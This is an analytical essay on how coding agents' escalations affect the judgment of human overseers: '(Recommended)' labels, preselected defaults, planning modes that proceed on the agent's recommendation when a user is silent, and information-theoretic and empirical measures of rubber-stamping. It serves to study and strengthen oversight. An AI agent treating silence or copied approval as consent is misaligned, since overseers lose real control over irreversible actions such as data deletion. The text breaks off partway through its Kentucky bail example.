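# How attaching a recommendation to an escalation affects the human overseer's judgment

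## What an escalation is, and what the human's answer is for

An escalation is a question or a request for approval that an AI system passes to a human before continuing a task. Systems escalate because they are unsure what to do, or because their operators do not let them take certain steps alone. The human who answers is the overseer, or reviewer. Many systems also mark the answer they favor, and that answer is the recommendation. A prediction or risk score alone, such as "73% likely to be fraud", is not a recommendation because it does not show whether the system favors blocking the payment.

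Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code regularly escalate to their users. These programs use a language model to read a code base, edit files and run commands on the user's machine. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, Claude stops and waits for the user's answer when it needs permission to use a tool, for instance to delete a file, or when it has a clarifying question about the task.

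How often an agent escalates depends partly on its settings. OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* describes three modes. In "Auto", the default, Codex edits files and runs commands inside the working folder, and asks before it goes outside that folder or uses the network. In "Read-only" it changes nothing until the user approves a plan, and in "Full Access" it doesn't ask. Codex has also had a working style, set out in the instruction file *Collaboration Style* (2026), in which the model makes reasonable assumptions and continues without asking the user to decide anything.

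### One query in five forms

Suppose a coding agent working on a small online shop is told to "clean up inactive customer accounts" and finds 1,200 accounts with no login for three years. It can delete them permanently or archive them, which hides them from the shop but keeps the records. The agent favors deletion because that leaves a simpler database. The shop's owner knows that the bookkeeper needs the old orders for a tax audit, but nothing in the code shows this.

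The agent can put this to the owner in at least five ways.

| Form | What the owner sees | To agree with the agent | To disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What should happen to the 1,200 inactive accounts?" | Write an answer | Write an answer |
| Neutral list | 1. Archive; 2. Delete | One key | One key |
| List with a recommendation | 1. Delete (Recommended); 2. Archive | One key | One key, against advice |
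| Preselected option | The two options, with the cursor already on "Delete" | Enter, or in some designs nothing at all | Move the cursor, then Enter |
| Approve-or-deny request | "Run this command?" above a line of code that deletes the accounts | One key | One key, then an explanation of what to do instead |

The owner learns almost nothing about the agent's view from the open question, except that the agent stopped to ask. This form also takes the most effort to answer, because the owner has to think of the possibilities and type one out, and may not know that archiving is possible. But the tax audit is most likely to come up this way, because the owner has to start from what they know.

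A neutral list shows which options the agent found feasible. Agreeing with the agent takes the same effort as disagreeing, and the owner can't easily tell which option the agent favors. But a list without room for free text hides a third option, which is to export the orders and then delete the accounts.

Adding "(Recommended)" to an option shows the owner which one the agent ranks first. Disagreeing takes the same number of keystrokes as before, but it may be harder because the owner now has to suppose that the agent overlooked something, and may feel a need to be able to say what.

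Preselecting an option is more ambiguous, because a cursor has to start somewhere. The owner can't tell whether it sits on "Delete" because the agent favors deletion or because "Delete" comes first. Either way, "Delete" is now the default, meaning the option that takes effect, or already has the cursor on it, if the person does nothing more. For example, Cunningham's *Refine request_user_input TUI interactions and option UX* (2026), a change to Codex's terminal interface, added a confirmation dialog for users who submit a set of questions with some unanswered. The dialog offers "Proceed", the default, and "Go back".

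The approve-or-deny request gives the owner the most information about what the agent is about to do and the least about the alternatives. The owner sees the exact command but no longer sees archiving as an option. A bare "no" also doesn't tell the agent what to do instead, so a useful refusal takes more effort than an approval.

An escalation can recommend one answer and default to another. In a code sample from Anthropic's guide, the program prints Claude's proposed action and waits for "y" or "n", treating any input other than "y" as a denial. The proposal implies that the system favors going ahead, but a careless keystroke blocks the action. When the cursor is already on "Delete", a careless keystroke approves what the agent proposed.

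### Current practice in coding agents

Codex and Claude Code both use the list with a recommendation. Rao's *Feat*, the January 2026 code change that added a question tool to Codex, includes this rule for writing options: "Put the recommended option first and suffix its label with '(Recommended)'." The instructions for Claude Code's question tool, AskUserQuestion, specify the same position and label but begin with a condition: "If you recommend a specific option". A model following Claude Code's instructions can therefore leave the list neutral when it has no favorite, but the Codex rule has no such exception.

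LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, does it differently. In *ASK_USER_SYSTEM_PROMPT*, the instructions for its `ask_user` tool, LangChain tells the model to use the tool sparingly, keep questions concise, offer multiple choice when there are clear options, and use text input for free-form replies. The prompt doesn't mention a favored option, but it doesn't forbid a recommendation either, and a model might add one unprompted.

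The query format also leaves little room to explain a recommendation. Rao's schema limits a Codex query to one to three questions with two or three options each. Each option gets a label of one to five words and one short sentence on its consequences. Claude's tool, according to Anthropic, takes one to four questions with two to four options. In *Structured Input Showdown*, the blogger jianliao gave several coding tools the same prescribed questions and found that the models rewrote them before display. Claude Code abbreviated long descriptions, and Codex often cut the content to bare keywords. The test included option descriptions of more than 100 words, so ordinary queries may lose less. Still, the shop owner could easily see little more than "Delete (Recommended)" and "Archive", without the agent's reasons for its recommendation.

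Users of both products can say more than the options allow. In Codex, according to Cunningham, a number key picks an option and Tab opens a notes field. Claude Code has a notes field and an "Other" row for the user's own text. So the user can always tell the agent about the tax audit, but doing so always takes more work than pressing 1.

The differences are sharper when nobody answers. In Codex's planning mode, the model works out a detailed plan before it changes any files. The instructions for this mode sort open points into two groups. The first is facts that the agent could discover by looking through the code. It should look first, and if it must still ask, under *Improve plan mode prompt* it should offer concrete candidates and recommend one. The second is preferences and tradeoffs, which OpenAI's *plan prompt* describes as "not discoverable". For these, the model offers two to four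 options and "a recommended default". If the user does not reply, it proceeds with the recommended option and records it as an assumption in the final plan.

When a question falls in the prompt's category of things the agent cannot find out, the agent's recommendation still becomes the answer unless someone objects. This is a little odd, but there is a fair defense. Another version of the prompt calls for a default that fits the user's apparent goals, which the agent can often infer, and recording the assumption gives the user a second chance to object, provided they read the list of assumptions.

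Claude Code does not treat its recommendation as the default answer. According to Anthropic's release note, its questions have not auto-continued by default since July 2026. A user can switch on a timeout of 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes. Anthropic explains that when the timeout runs out, the dialog submits whatever the user had already selected, with a notice to Claude that the user may be away. Claude then uses its own judgment and can ask again later. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026) points out that the dialog submits the currently selected option, if any, and not the "Recommended" one. Claude will presumably often do what it had recommended anyway, but the user's silence is not recorded as consent.

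According to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a request for approval to run a command can include the command, the folder it will run in and a reason, all of which are optional. The user can accept, accept for the whole session, accept and add a standing rule, decline or cancel. Anthropic lists a wider range of answers: approve, approve with changes, approve and remember, reject with a reason, suggest an alternative, or redirect Claude entirely. Both companies let users give a single "yes" that also covers requests they have not seen yet, which matters for people who face many requests in a row.

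Planning can also end in something close to an approve-or-deny decision. Ronacher (2025) reproduced on his blog the instructions for Claude Code's planning mode, which require the model's final plan file to contain only the recommended approach, not the alternatives. This makes the file shorter, but a user who wants to consider the options the model rejected has to remember them or think of them again.

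### Four uses of an answer

Whether any of this is a problem depends on what the human's answer is for. People who build and run these systems want at least four things from it, and they often have to get all of them from a single keypress.

The most obvious purpose of the human's answer is a good decision in the case at hand. The accounts should end up deleted or archived, whichever is right, no matter whose idea it was. A recommendation can help a good deal with this, because the agent has read the whole code base and the owner hasn't. Suppose a reviewer has to answer 100 yes/no questions, with "yes" and "no" equally likely to be right. The reviewer working alone is right 75% of the time, the system's recommendation is right 80% of the time, and the two make their errors independently. On average, the reviewer gets 75 questions right alone, but would get 80 right, and finish sooner, by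 repeating every recommendation. By this measure, the recommendation improves the decisions even if the reviewer stops thinking.

Operators also want the human to catch the system's mistakes. The system is wrong on 20 of the 100 questions. The reviewer who works alone disagrees with it on 15 of those 20, and the one who repeats every recommendation disagrees on none. Repeating the recommendations therefore raises the reviewer's accuracy from 75 to 80 percent but removes the check completely. The independent reviewer also objects wrongly to 20 of the system's 80 correct answers, so someone has to spend time sorting the good objections from the bad. Whether that time is well spent depends on the stakes. If a wrong "delete" destroys records that nobody can restore, while a wrong "archive" wastes some disk space, then 15 catches may well justify 20 false alarms.

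Recommendations can also help the owner catch mistakes. An owner who sees "Delete (Recommended)" may realize that the agent doesn't know about the audit. With a neutral list, the owner would not have seen this, and the agent might have kept acting on the same wrong assumption for its next ten steps. But this only works if the owner looks at the recommendation critically, and a label that makes agreement easy may discourage that.

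There are also questions only the human can answer, such as whether the owner wants a tidy database more than a complete history, or whether anyone still needs those orders. The 80% figure doesn't apply to these questions, because an agent can be good with code and still know little about the owner's wishes or the bookkeeper's work. But the word "Recommended" looks the same in both situations, and an owner may extend the trust the agent has earned on technical questions to questions of preference. Often this does no harm, and people with no strong preference may be glad of a suggestion. It does harm when the owner has a reason to choose differently but accepts the recommendation before thinking of it. The agent then can't tell whether the owner wants the accounts deleted or just pressed 1.

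Finally, developers may store the answers as labels, either to train the model on people's choices or to evaluate its recommendations. If reviewers repeat every recommendation and developers treat their answers as correct, the system scores 100% even if only 80% of its recommendations are right. Training on those answers teaches the model to do what it already did, including its mistakes.

The uses of the human's answer can conflict even without a recommendation. Anthropic notes that when a user approves an action with changes, Claude sees the result "but isn't told you changed anything". The case comes out right, but the system receives no explicit sign that its proposal needed fixing. A recommendation makes this conflict routine, because accepting it is the quickest way to decide the case and also the reply that is hardest to interpret for any other purpose.

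### Anchoring, defaults and automation bias

Psychologists and engineers had names for several of the effects involved long before coding agents existed.

Anchoring is the tendency of a person's estimate to move toward a value they saw first. If the agent writes that the cleanup will take the shop offline for about ten minutes, and the owner then tries to estimate the downtime independently, the owner's estimate will tend to be closer to ten minutes than it would have been otherwise. Anchoring could also affect a choice without numbers, such as whether to archive or delete the old orders, by shifting the owner's sense of how likely anyone is to need them.

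A default can take effect without persuading anyone. If the recommended option is to delete 1,200 accounts, and a rule applies that option when a question goes unanswered, the owner can walk away from the screen and the accounts will be deleted without the owner having formed an opinion. Defaults can also influence people who do pay attention, for example because they read the preselected option as advice.

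Automation bias means accepting an automated suggestion without checking it enough, or missing what the suggestion leaves out. In the shop, the owner would make the first mistake by pressing 1 without opening the order history. The second mistake, which is easier to overlook, would be not thinking about invoices because the agent never mentioned them.

These effects call for different remedies. Taking the cursor off "Delete" weakens the default but doesn't change the anchor. Asking the owner to look harder might help one who never looked at the accounts, but it may do little for an anchored owner, who may have examined them carefully and still ended up too close to the agent's view. The log records the same selection, "Delete (Recommended)", in all these cases, and also when the owner checked everything, wasn't swayed, and found that the agent was right.

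The question is therefore how much information about the right choice the human's answer adds beyond the recommendation attached to the query. If much of that information is lost, it matters which of these effects causes the loss, and whether some way of asking can keep most of the saved effort while the human's "yes" remains informative.

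## Measuring how much independent information an answer carries

Suppose a third person has to bet on the right answer to an escalation. This bettor has seen the recommendation and knows how often the system is right. The overseer's answer carries independent information if learning it would change the odds the bettor offers. An overseer can feel confident in an answer that would leave those odds unchanged.

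Information theory puts a number on this. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a yes/no question with even odds. Write T for the right answer, R for the recommendation and H for the human's answer. Independent information is then the conditional mutual information

I(H; T | R)

or the average number of bits by which H reduces uncertainty about T for someone who already knows R. The chain rule shows where it fits:

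I(H, R; T) = I(R; T) + I(H; T | R)

The left side is the total information that the recommendation and the human's answer together carry about the right answer. I(R; T) is the information the recommendation carries on its own, and the rest comes from the human.

### A reviewer who sometimes defers

In the earlier example of 100 yes/no questions, the reviewer alone is right 75% of the time, the system is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Now suppose the reviewer repeats the recommendation without thinking on some share of the questions, called the deference rate, and answers the rest independently. Whether the reviewer defers on a question doesn't depend on how hard it is.

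Before anyone answers, the bettor faces one bit of uncertainty. After seeing a recommendation that is right 80% of the time, the bettor still faces

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits

so the recommendation has supplied 0.278 bits.

A reviewer who never defers agrees with the system on 65 of the 100 questions. Both are right on 60 (0.8 × 0.75) and both are wrong on 5 (0.2 × 0.25). When they agree, the recommendation is right 60 times out of 65, or 92%, which leaves 0.391 bits of uncertainty. They disagree on the other 35. The system is right on 20 of those, or 57%, which leaves 0.985 bits. The average is 0.65 × 0.391 + 0.35 × 0.985 = 0.599 bits. The reviewer's answers therefore cut the uncertainty from 0.722 to 0.599 bits, so they carry 0.123 bits of independent information per question.

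At a deference rate of 50%, disagreements fall by half, to 17.5. Each is as informative as before, since the system is still right in 57% of them. But agreements rise to 82.5, and the recommendation is right in only 85% of them. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.679 bits, so the answers carry 0.043 bits. At 90% deference, the overseer and the system agree on 96.5 questions. An agreement then raises the probability that the recommendation is right from 80% to just 81%, and the answers carry 0.007 bits.

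| Deference rate | Agreement with the system | Human's accuracy | System errors caught | Independent information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 75% | 75% | 0.123 bits |
| 50% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 37.5% | 0.043 bits |
| 90% | 96.5% | 79.5% | 7.5% | 0.007 bits |

The accuracy column is a weighted average. At 50% deference, half the answers are the reviewer's own and are right 75% of the time, and the other half follow the recommendation and are right 80% of the time. The reviewer can catch an error only when answering independently, so the catch rate is 75% times the share of questions on which the reviewer doesn't defer. A manager who tracked only accuracy would see steady improvement from the top row to the bottom, even as the check on the system almost disappears.

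The information also falls faster than the catch rate. At 50% deference, half the catches remain, but only about a third of the information. A copied "yes" looks the same in the log as a considered one, so the copies make the real agreements less informative too. If the log marked which answers the reviewer had copied, half the information (0.061 bits) would remain.

All this assumes that the reviewer and the system make their errors independently, which is optimistic. Suppose the reviewer never defers and is still right 75% of the time, but tends to err on the same questions as the system, answering correctly on 85% of the questions the system gets right and only 35% of those it gets wrong. These answers carry just 0.027 bits, less than those of the independent reviewer who copies half the time. A low figure therefore doesn't show that the recommendation caused the loss of information. Testing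 that requires comparing answers given with and without the recommendation, for instance by hiding it on a random share of queries (random withholding).

### What the information is worth

In the running example, the system is still right 57% of the time when the reviewer who never defers raises an objection. A system designed only to maximize accuracy would therefore ignore every objection, and the 0.123 bits would not change its accuracy.

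The value of the reviewer's answers depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that a needless archiving does one unit of harm and a wrong deletion does three. Over 100 recommendations to delete, the reviewer's 15 catches then prevent 45 units of harm and the 20 false alarms cause 20, so the answers prevent a net 25 units. At 50% deference they prevent 12.5, and at 90% they prevent 2.5.

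Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, connect the two ways of counting. They define the value of a signal as the most it could reduce a decision-maker's expected loss, and its marginal value as the value of both signals together minus the value of the one the decision-maker already has. Under log loss, a penalty for probability forecasts that grows steeply when a confident forecast is wrong, the value of a signal is its mutual information with the truth. They use this to ask what an AI adds to a human, but the same algebra applies to what a human adds to an AI. Under log loss, the marginal value of the human's answer given the AI's recommendation is I(H; T | R).

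With other losses, an answer's value can be higher or lower than its bit count suggests. Amin and colleagues describe a rare disease that a doctor should treat only above some threshold of confidence. The doctor's evidence and the AI's may each be too weak to cross the threshold, and so worth little alone, but together they can be worth a lot. The bit count is therefore best read as a measure of the information an answer makes available, and an operator who knows the stakes should also work out directly how much harm errors would do.

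### When the overseer's own view can be recovered

A recommendation can distort a numerical answer without destroying the information in it. Suppose the agent suggests that the cleanup will take the shop offline for ten minutes, and the owner, who would otherwise have said 30, settles on 20. A simple model treats the final answer y as a weighted average of the owner's own estimate x and the suggested value r:

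y = (1 − w)x + wr

Here w is the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance that the owner moves toward the agent's number. Anyone who knows that w is 0.5 can work backwards:

x = (y − wr) / (1 − w) = (20 − 5) / 0.5 = 30

The answer of 20 is misleading if taken at face value, but it still contains everything the owner knew. For a given r, each x gives a different y, so y carries as much independent information as x.

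In practice people round, hesitate and mistype, and the formula magnifies this noise by 1/(1 − w). If w is 0.5, an error of two minutes in y becomes an error of four minutes in x. If w is 0.9, an owner whose own estimate is 30 would answer 12. If the owner rounds that to 10, the formula returns 10, the agent's number, instead of 30. Weights in the middle of the range do occur. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) estimated weights of 0.55 on participants' own estimates and 0.44 on the AI's, which would magnify noise by a factor of about 1.8.

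The correction also requires knowing w. If the true weight is 0.3 and the owner answers 24, an analyst who assumes 0.5 reconstructs an estimate of 38. An average weight from an experiment doesn't give the right weight for one owner on one question, especially if people rely less on the recommendation when they are surer of their own estimate. The correction is probably more reliable for averages over many answers than for any single answer.

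When an owner copies a "yes", no formula can recover what they would have chosen alone, because the answer is the same either way. Economists study this problem in the theory of information cascades, which Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) review in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. In the simplest model, people choose in turn whether to adopt or reject something. Each person has a private hint about which is better and can see earlier people's choices but not their hints. If Ann and Bob have both adopted, Carol does best to adopt too, even if her own hint favors rejecting. Her choice then reveals nothing about her hint, and everyone after her is in the same position.

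If Ann goes first and is even slightly better informed than Bob, he should copy her at once. The reviewer in the running example is in Bob's position. If the employer rewards only correct answers, the reviewer's best policy is to defer on every question, so doing so needn't be a sign of laziness. Copying can also help the copier in practice. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants did better when they could see other people's actions as well as the information behind them, but it notes that if everyone only imitated, the information could not affect anyone's actions.

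Bikhchandani and colleagues explain why numbers are usually safer. When people can choose from a continuous range, a small change in what they privately know normally produces a small change in what they choose, so the choice still reveals some of their private information. As an exception, they give a model in which only an exactly correct choice is rewarded, and people copy an earlier number outright. In the shop, the owner would simply accept "ten minutes". The weight w is then 1, and the formula divides by zero.

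The owner may also have no private view to recover. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a person who receives advice and then decides how much more evidence to pay for. The advice can make further checking seem pointless. If the owner never opens the order history, no calculation can recover what they would have found there. However, Chen and colleagues prove that when the world can be in only two states, such advice never lowers the average quality of an ideal reasoner's decisions, even after accounting for the evidence they no longer gather.

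That is reassuring, but it doesn't cover every approve-or-deny request, because a choice between two actions can depend on more than two states. In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient who may be at low risk, severely ill or in a group that the treatment harms. With three states, advice can be convincing enough that the doctor skips needed tests and makes worse decisions. The shop owner's yes or no could likewise depend on whether the old orders are useless, useful for the audit or required by law.

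### Agreement and influence

Operators can easily measure how often reviewers accept recommendations, but they can't conclude from a high rate alone that the system is good or that the reviewers have stopped thinking. If a reviewer and a system are each right 95% of the time and make independent errors, they agree on 90.5% of questions, and the reviewer's answers carry about 0.167 bits of independent information. The weaker reviewer from the running example reaches the same 90.5% by copying 73% of the recommendations, and carries about 0.021 bits. A low rate doesn't prove independent judgment either, because a reviewer who answers by tossing a coin agrees with the system half the time and adds no information.

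When a reviewer answers both before and after seeing the advice, researchers can separate agreement from influence. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, analysed four studies of medical diagnosis that used this design. The paper reports 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the groups it describes add up to 314 people. Its influence index is the chance-adjusted agreement between the final answer and the AI, minus the same figure for the first answer. The index is zero if the clinicians agreed with the AI just as much before seeing its advice.

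| Study | Final agreement with the AI | Decisions changed after advice | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 71% | 6% | 0.00 |
| Spine X-ray | 72% | 24% | 0.27 |
| ECG | 79% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Endoscopy | 81% | 8% | 0.13 |

The MRI and X-ray studies have almost the same agreement rate but are at opposite ends of the influence scale. The MRI agreement rate is about what one would expect if the radiologists mostly ignored the advice. Their first answers were right 79% of the time and the AI was right 80% of the time, so with independent errors on yes/no questions, they would have agreed on 67% of cases without any influence. The MRI study's influence index of zero may be slightly too low, since every subgroup the paper reports separately has a small positive index.

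Campagner and colleagues also sort the decisions by whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were right, which separates over-reliance from under-reliance. Their measure of automation bias compares how often clinicians gave up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they resisted it. Values well above 1 indicate a problem. In the MRI study this measure was 0.02, but the matching measure for clinicians who kept a wrong answer against right advice was 6.94. These radiologists relied on the AI too little, which the agreement rate of 71% does not show on its own.

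But a person can be uninfluenced by the AI and still add no information. The coin-tosser who never changes an answer, for example, has an influence index of zero. The index also counts a move toward the AI the same way whether the AI was right or wrong. Measuring what the human adds therefore requires knowing the correct answers.

### Tests against the right answer

The most direct test is whether human answers still predict the truth among cases that look identical to the algorithm. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduced a procedure for this, ExpertTest. It pairs cases that have the same inputs, swaps the two human answers in each pair with 50% probability, and repeats the swapping many times. If the humans know nothing beyond those inputs, the shuffled answers should match the truth about as well as the real ones. If the real answers do clearly better,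 the humans must be using other information.

The test can also match cases on the algorithm's prediction instead of its inputs. An operator could likewise match cases on the recommendation, to test exactly the hypothesis that I(H; T | R) is zero. A reviewer who copies every recommendation gives the same answer to both cases in each pair, so swapping the answers changes nothing.

Alur and colleagues tried ExpertTest on 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Hospitals often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as pulse and hemoglobin. The physicians' decisions to admit or discharge correctly predicted who would need hospital care only 55% of the time, largely because they admitted 86% of patients to avoid missing a dangerous case. A rule of admitting only patients with a score above 7 was right 79% of the time. But in 1,000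 pairs of patients with identical inputs to the score, swapping the physicians' decisions would have made them less accurate in 42 pairs and more accurate in only 2. So the physicians used information that the score missed, even though their decisions were less accurate overall. That information may include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which a physician can ask about but the score leaves out.

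ExpertTest detects whether an answer carries independent information, but doesn't measure how much. It also needs a lot of data when reviewers defer. In the running example, if the reviewer never defers, swapping the reviewer's answers within 100 pairs that have the same recommendation would make them worse in about 18 pairs and better in 2. If the reviewer defers 90% of the time, those numbers fall to about 2.3 and 0.7, and an operator would need something like 1,000 pairs to be confident that the difference wasn't luck. Matching is also hard when cases have many features, as most requests from a coding agent do.

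*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much better an ideal decision-maker could do with an extra source of information. To apply this to a reviewer, an analyst trains one model to predict the right answer from the recommendations alone, and another to predict it from the recommendations and the reviewer's answers together. The analyst then picks the best action under each model and compares the average payoffs. Because the analyst sets the payoffs explicitly, catching a wrong deletion can count for more than avoiding a needless archiving.

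In a test on chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues found that radiologists' written reports added value to the predictions of all five AI models they tried, and that each model added value to the reports. They also reanalyzed an experiment on spotting deepfake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available value, while people's answers contained about 15% without the AI and about 30% when they could see its predictions. These percentages measure the total value of each set of answers, not how much the people added to the AI. They do show that the participants were far from simply copying the AI, and that they gained much less from it than they could have.

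All of these tests become harder to interpret when the human's answer changes what happens next. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, ran a version of ExpertTest on student advising at Georgia State University, where advisors could choose from 20 kinds of intervention. Five kinds predicted students' later results beyond what the administrative data could explain. This might be because advisors knew which students needed them, but it may also be because the interventions worked or because the students differed from the start. For example, students who ask for help with next term's schedule are likely to come back anyway. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of actions and outcomes alone can't distinguish between these explanations. They therefore also read the advisors' notes, which often mentioned money troubles and personal circumstances that the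 algorithm had no access to.

Escalations have the same problem. If the shop owner says "archive", the operator can learn whether the objection was right by checking a year later whether anyone opened the old orders. If the owner approves the deletion, any evidence that it was a mistake may disappear with the accounts.

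## Marking one option as recommended: ease, endorsement and blame

Suppose the coding agent has already told the shop's owner that it favors deleting the 1,200 inactive accounts. If it then shows a list with "(Recommended)" next to "Delete", the label adds no facts, but it can still make the owner more likely to choose that option. Agreeing may take less work than disagreeing, and the owner may read a formal label as firmer advice than a passing remark. An owner who followed a recommendation can also put some of the blame on it if the deletion goes wrong.

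These effects discourage different objections. Extra work deters the owner from raising objections that don't seem worth typing out, and implied advice deters them from raising weakly held ones. Fear of blame can deter them from raising even an objection they are fairly sure of, if acting on it and being wrong would be hard to explain to anyone else.

### Less work, or implied advice?

Most of the research concerns defaults rather than labels, and the most famous example is organ donation. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) note in *When and why defaults influence decisions* that teachers of the subject often show a chart from a 2003 study by the behavioral scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein. It compares European countries where people must register to become donors (opt-in) with countries where everybody is a donor unless they register an objection (opt-out). Between 4%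 and 28% of people counted as consenting in the four opt-in countries, compared with 86% to almost 100% in the opt-out countries.

Changing one's status in those countries meant filling out forms, making phone calls or sending mail, so effort could explain much of the gap. Johnson and Goldstein therefore also ran an online experiment in which changing the default took one click. They asked 161 people to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. When the state's default was "not a donor", 42% chose to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was "donor". The effort of one click is unlikely to explain that 40-point gap.

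A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% of them chose to be donors. So the "donor" default barely changed people's choices, while the "not a donor" default cut consent almost in half. The same could happen in the shop. If most owners would delete old accounts without prompting, a label on "Delete" changes few answers, but a label on "Archive" might change many. An operator can't tell from the acceptance rate alone how many answers the label changed, and needs to compare it with answers to a list with no label.

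People may stay with a default because they read it as advice, not only because switching takes effort. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. They concluded that defaults work partly because the choice of default can reveal what the policymaker thinks, and people take it as a recommendation. On this account, people may stay with a default because they reasonably suppose that somebody chose it for a reason, rather than out of laziness.

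People look for such hints even where nobody has given one. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a preregistered replication with 602 Americans, added a group that saw a policy with no default. These participants still drew conclusions about the policymakers' attitudes. This suggests that a list with no option marked may not be entirely neutral, since an owner can read a preference into the order of the options. Participants also thought that having no default was more like a default of not enrolling people than a default of enrolling them. If that carries over to software, a cursor resting on "Delete" will look more like advice than a cursor resting on "Leave the accounts alone".

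With a "(Recommended)" label, the owner no longer has to infer that the agent favors deletion. Whatever part of the default effect comes from implied advice should therefore apply to the label too, possibly more strongly. The part that comes from the effort of switching away from the default doesn't apply if the owner can choose either answer with a single keypress.

### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that compared an opt-out default with an opt-in default. On average, choices differed by 0.68 standard deviations. For yes-or-no choices, preselecting an option raised the share of people choosing it by about 27 percentage points. The results varied widely: 46 of the 58 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect, and two showed an effect in the opposite direction.

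To find out why, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how much each study's design was likely to involve endorsement, ease and "endowment", the feeling that the preselected option is the status quo and that leaving it would be a loss. Each one-point step on the endorsement scale, which ran from 0 to 2, was associated with an effect about 0.32 standard deviations larger. Endowment had a similar association, but ease had none.

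This is weaker evidence against ease than it looks. The coders were guessing what went on in participants' heads, and few of the studies made opting out much harder in one version than in another, although real institutions do. Jachimowicz and colleagues mention that Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarized statement. An approve-or-deny request is a mild version of this if approving takes one key but refusing usefully takes a typed explanation.

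The 27-point average also can't be applied directly to a "recommended" label, because it measures the difference between two opposite defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues excluded comparisons between a default and a forced choice. In the donor experiment, the neutral group's result was very close to one default's result and far from the other's.

A more serious dispute is whether published averages in this field mean much. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 200 studies of nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open, and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Studies that find nothing often stay unpublished, which inflates the published average. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed the same data to correct for this and put the average at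 0.04, close to zero.

That average covers defaults along with information labels, reminders and many other nudges, and Maier and colleagues accepted that some nudges might still work, because the effects varied so much. When Jachimowicz and colleagues ran their own checks on the default studies, one method suggested that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing, and adjusting for them raised the estimate from 0.68 to 0.80. But they warned that another of their tests is unreliable when results vary this widely, so the checks are inconclusive.

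The better evidence for default effects comes from the records of employers and courts, where researchers can count what thousands of people did. Those records don't provide a single number that an operator could apply to a coding agent. The size of the effect will probably depend on who the users are, how much they trust the agent and how much they already know.

A default can also have a large effect on recorded answers but a small effect on outcomes. The opt-in and opt-out countries differed by nearly 60 points in recorded consent, but Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out default raised actual donations by only about 16%, from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people. Relatives may object, and hospitals may lack the means to carry out a transplant. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019) likewise calls presumed consent "one factor among many" and stresses investment in the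 health care needed to recover organs. In organ donation, several people can still affect the outcome after the default has recorded consent, whereas a coding agent may act on a "yes" to deletion within a second.

### Requiring an answer

An operator who doesn't want silence to count as agreement can require an answer. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a large American financial firm that had done this more or less by accident. Until November 1997, the firm required new employees to hand in a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join its retirement savings plan. There was no real penalty for ignoring the form, but only about 5% of employees did so. The firm then switched to a telephone system, under which employees who did nothing stayed out of the plan.

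Three months after being hired, 69% of the employees who had to choose whether to join the plan were in it, compared with 41% of those who could call to join whenever they liked. The second group took about 30 months to reach 69%. Other features of the plan changed at the same time, but Carroll and colleagues believe these changes made joining more attractive for the second group, so the effect of requiring a choice may have been larger than the 28-point gap.

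They also checked whether the deadline had made people careless. After allowing for pay, age, sex and marital status, they found that savings rates varied less among employees who had to choose at once than among those who had 30 months. This is reassuring if variation is a sign of haphazard choices. But they note in a footnote that people might vary because they know things about their own finances, in which case less variation could mean less careful thought. Uniform approval from reviewers could likewise reflect either careful or careless judgment.

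In a model by Carroll and colleagues, requiring people to choose works best when they tend to procrastinate and the right answer differs widely from person to person. A default works better when most people would want the same thing, or when they know less about what is good for them than the person who sets it. By that standard, Codex's planning mode seems wrong to let the recommendation stand when a user doesn't answer a question of preference, because users differ most on those questions and know more about them than the agent does. But a wrong assumption in a plan is easier to correct than a wrong retirement default, which can cost years of savings.

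Requiring an answer doesn't reliably produce more agreement. Kessler and Roth (2014), in *Don't Take 'No' For An Answer*, found that organ donor registrations fell when California changed its registration question from opt-in to a required choice. An operator should judge a required choice by whether it makes the answers more informative, which a change in the number of yeses doesn't show.

### Recommendations to bail judges in Kentucky

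None of these studies separates a recommendation from the information behind it. In most real systems the two arrive together, so when people change their decisions, nobody can tell whether they responded to the prediction or to the recommendation. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a case where the recommendation arrived later.

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer calls a judge and describes the case, and the judge decides within minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail before trial. From March 2011, the officers used a checklist to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. They scored each case from 0 to 24 points but told judges only whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24).

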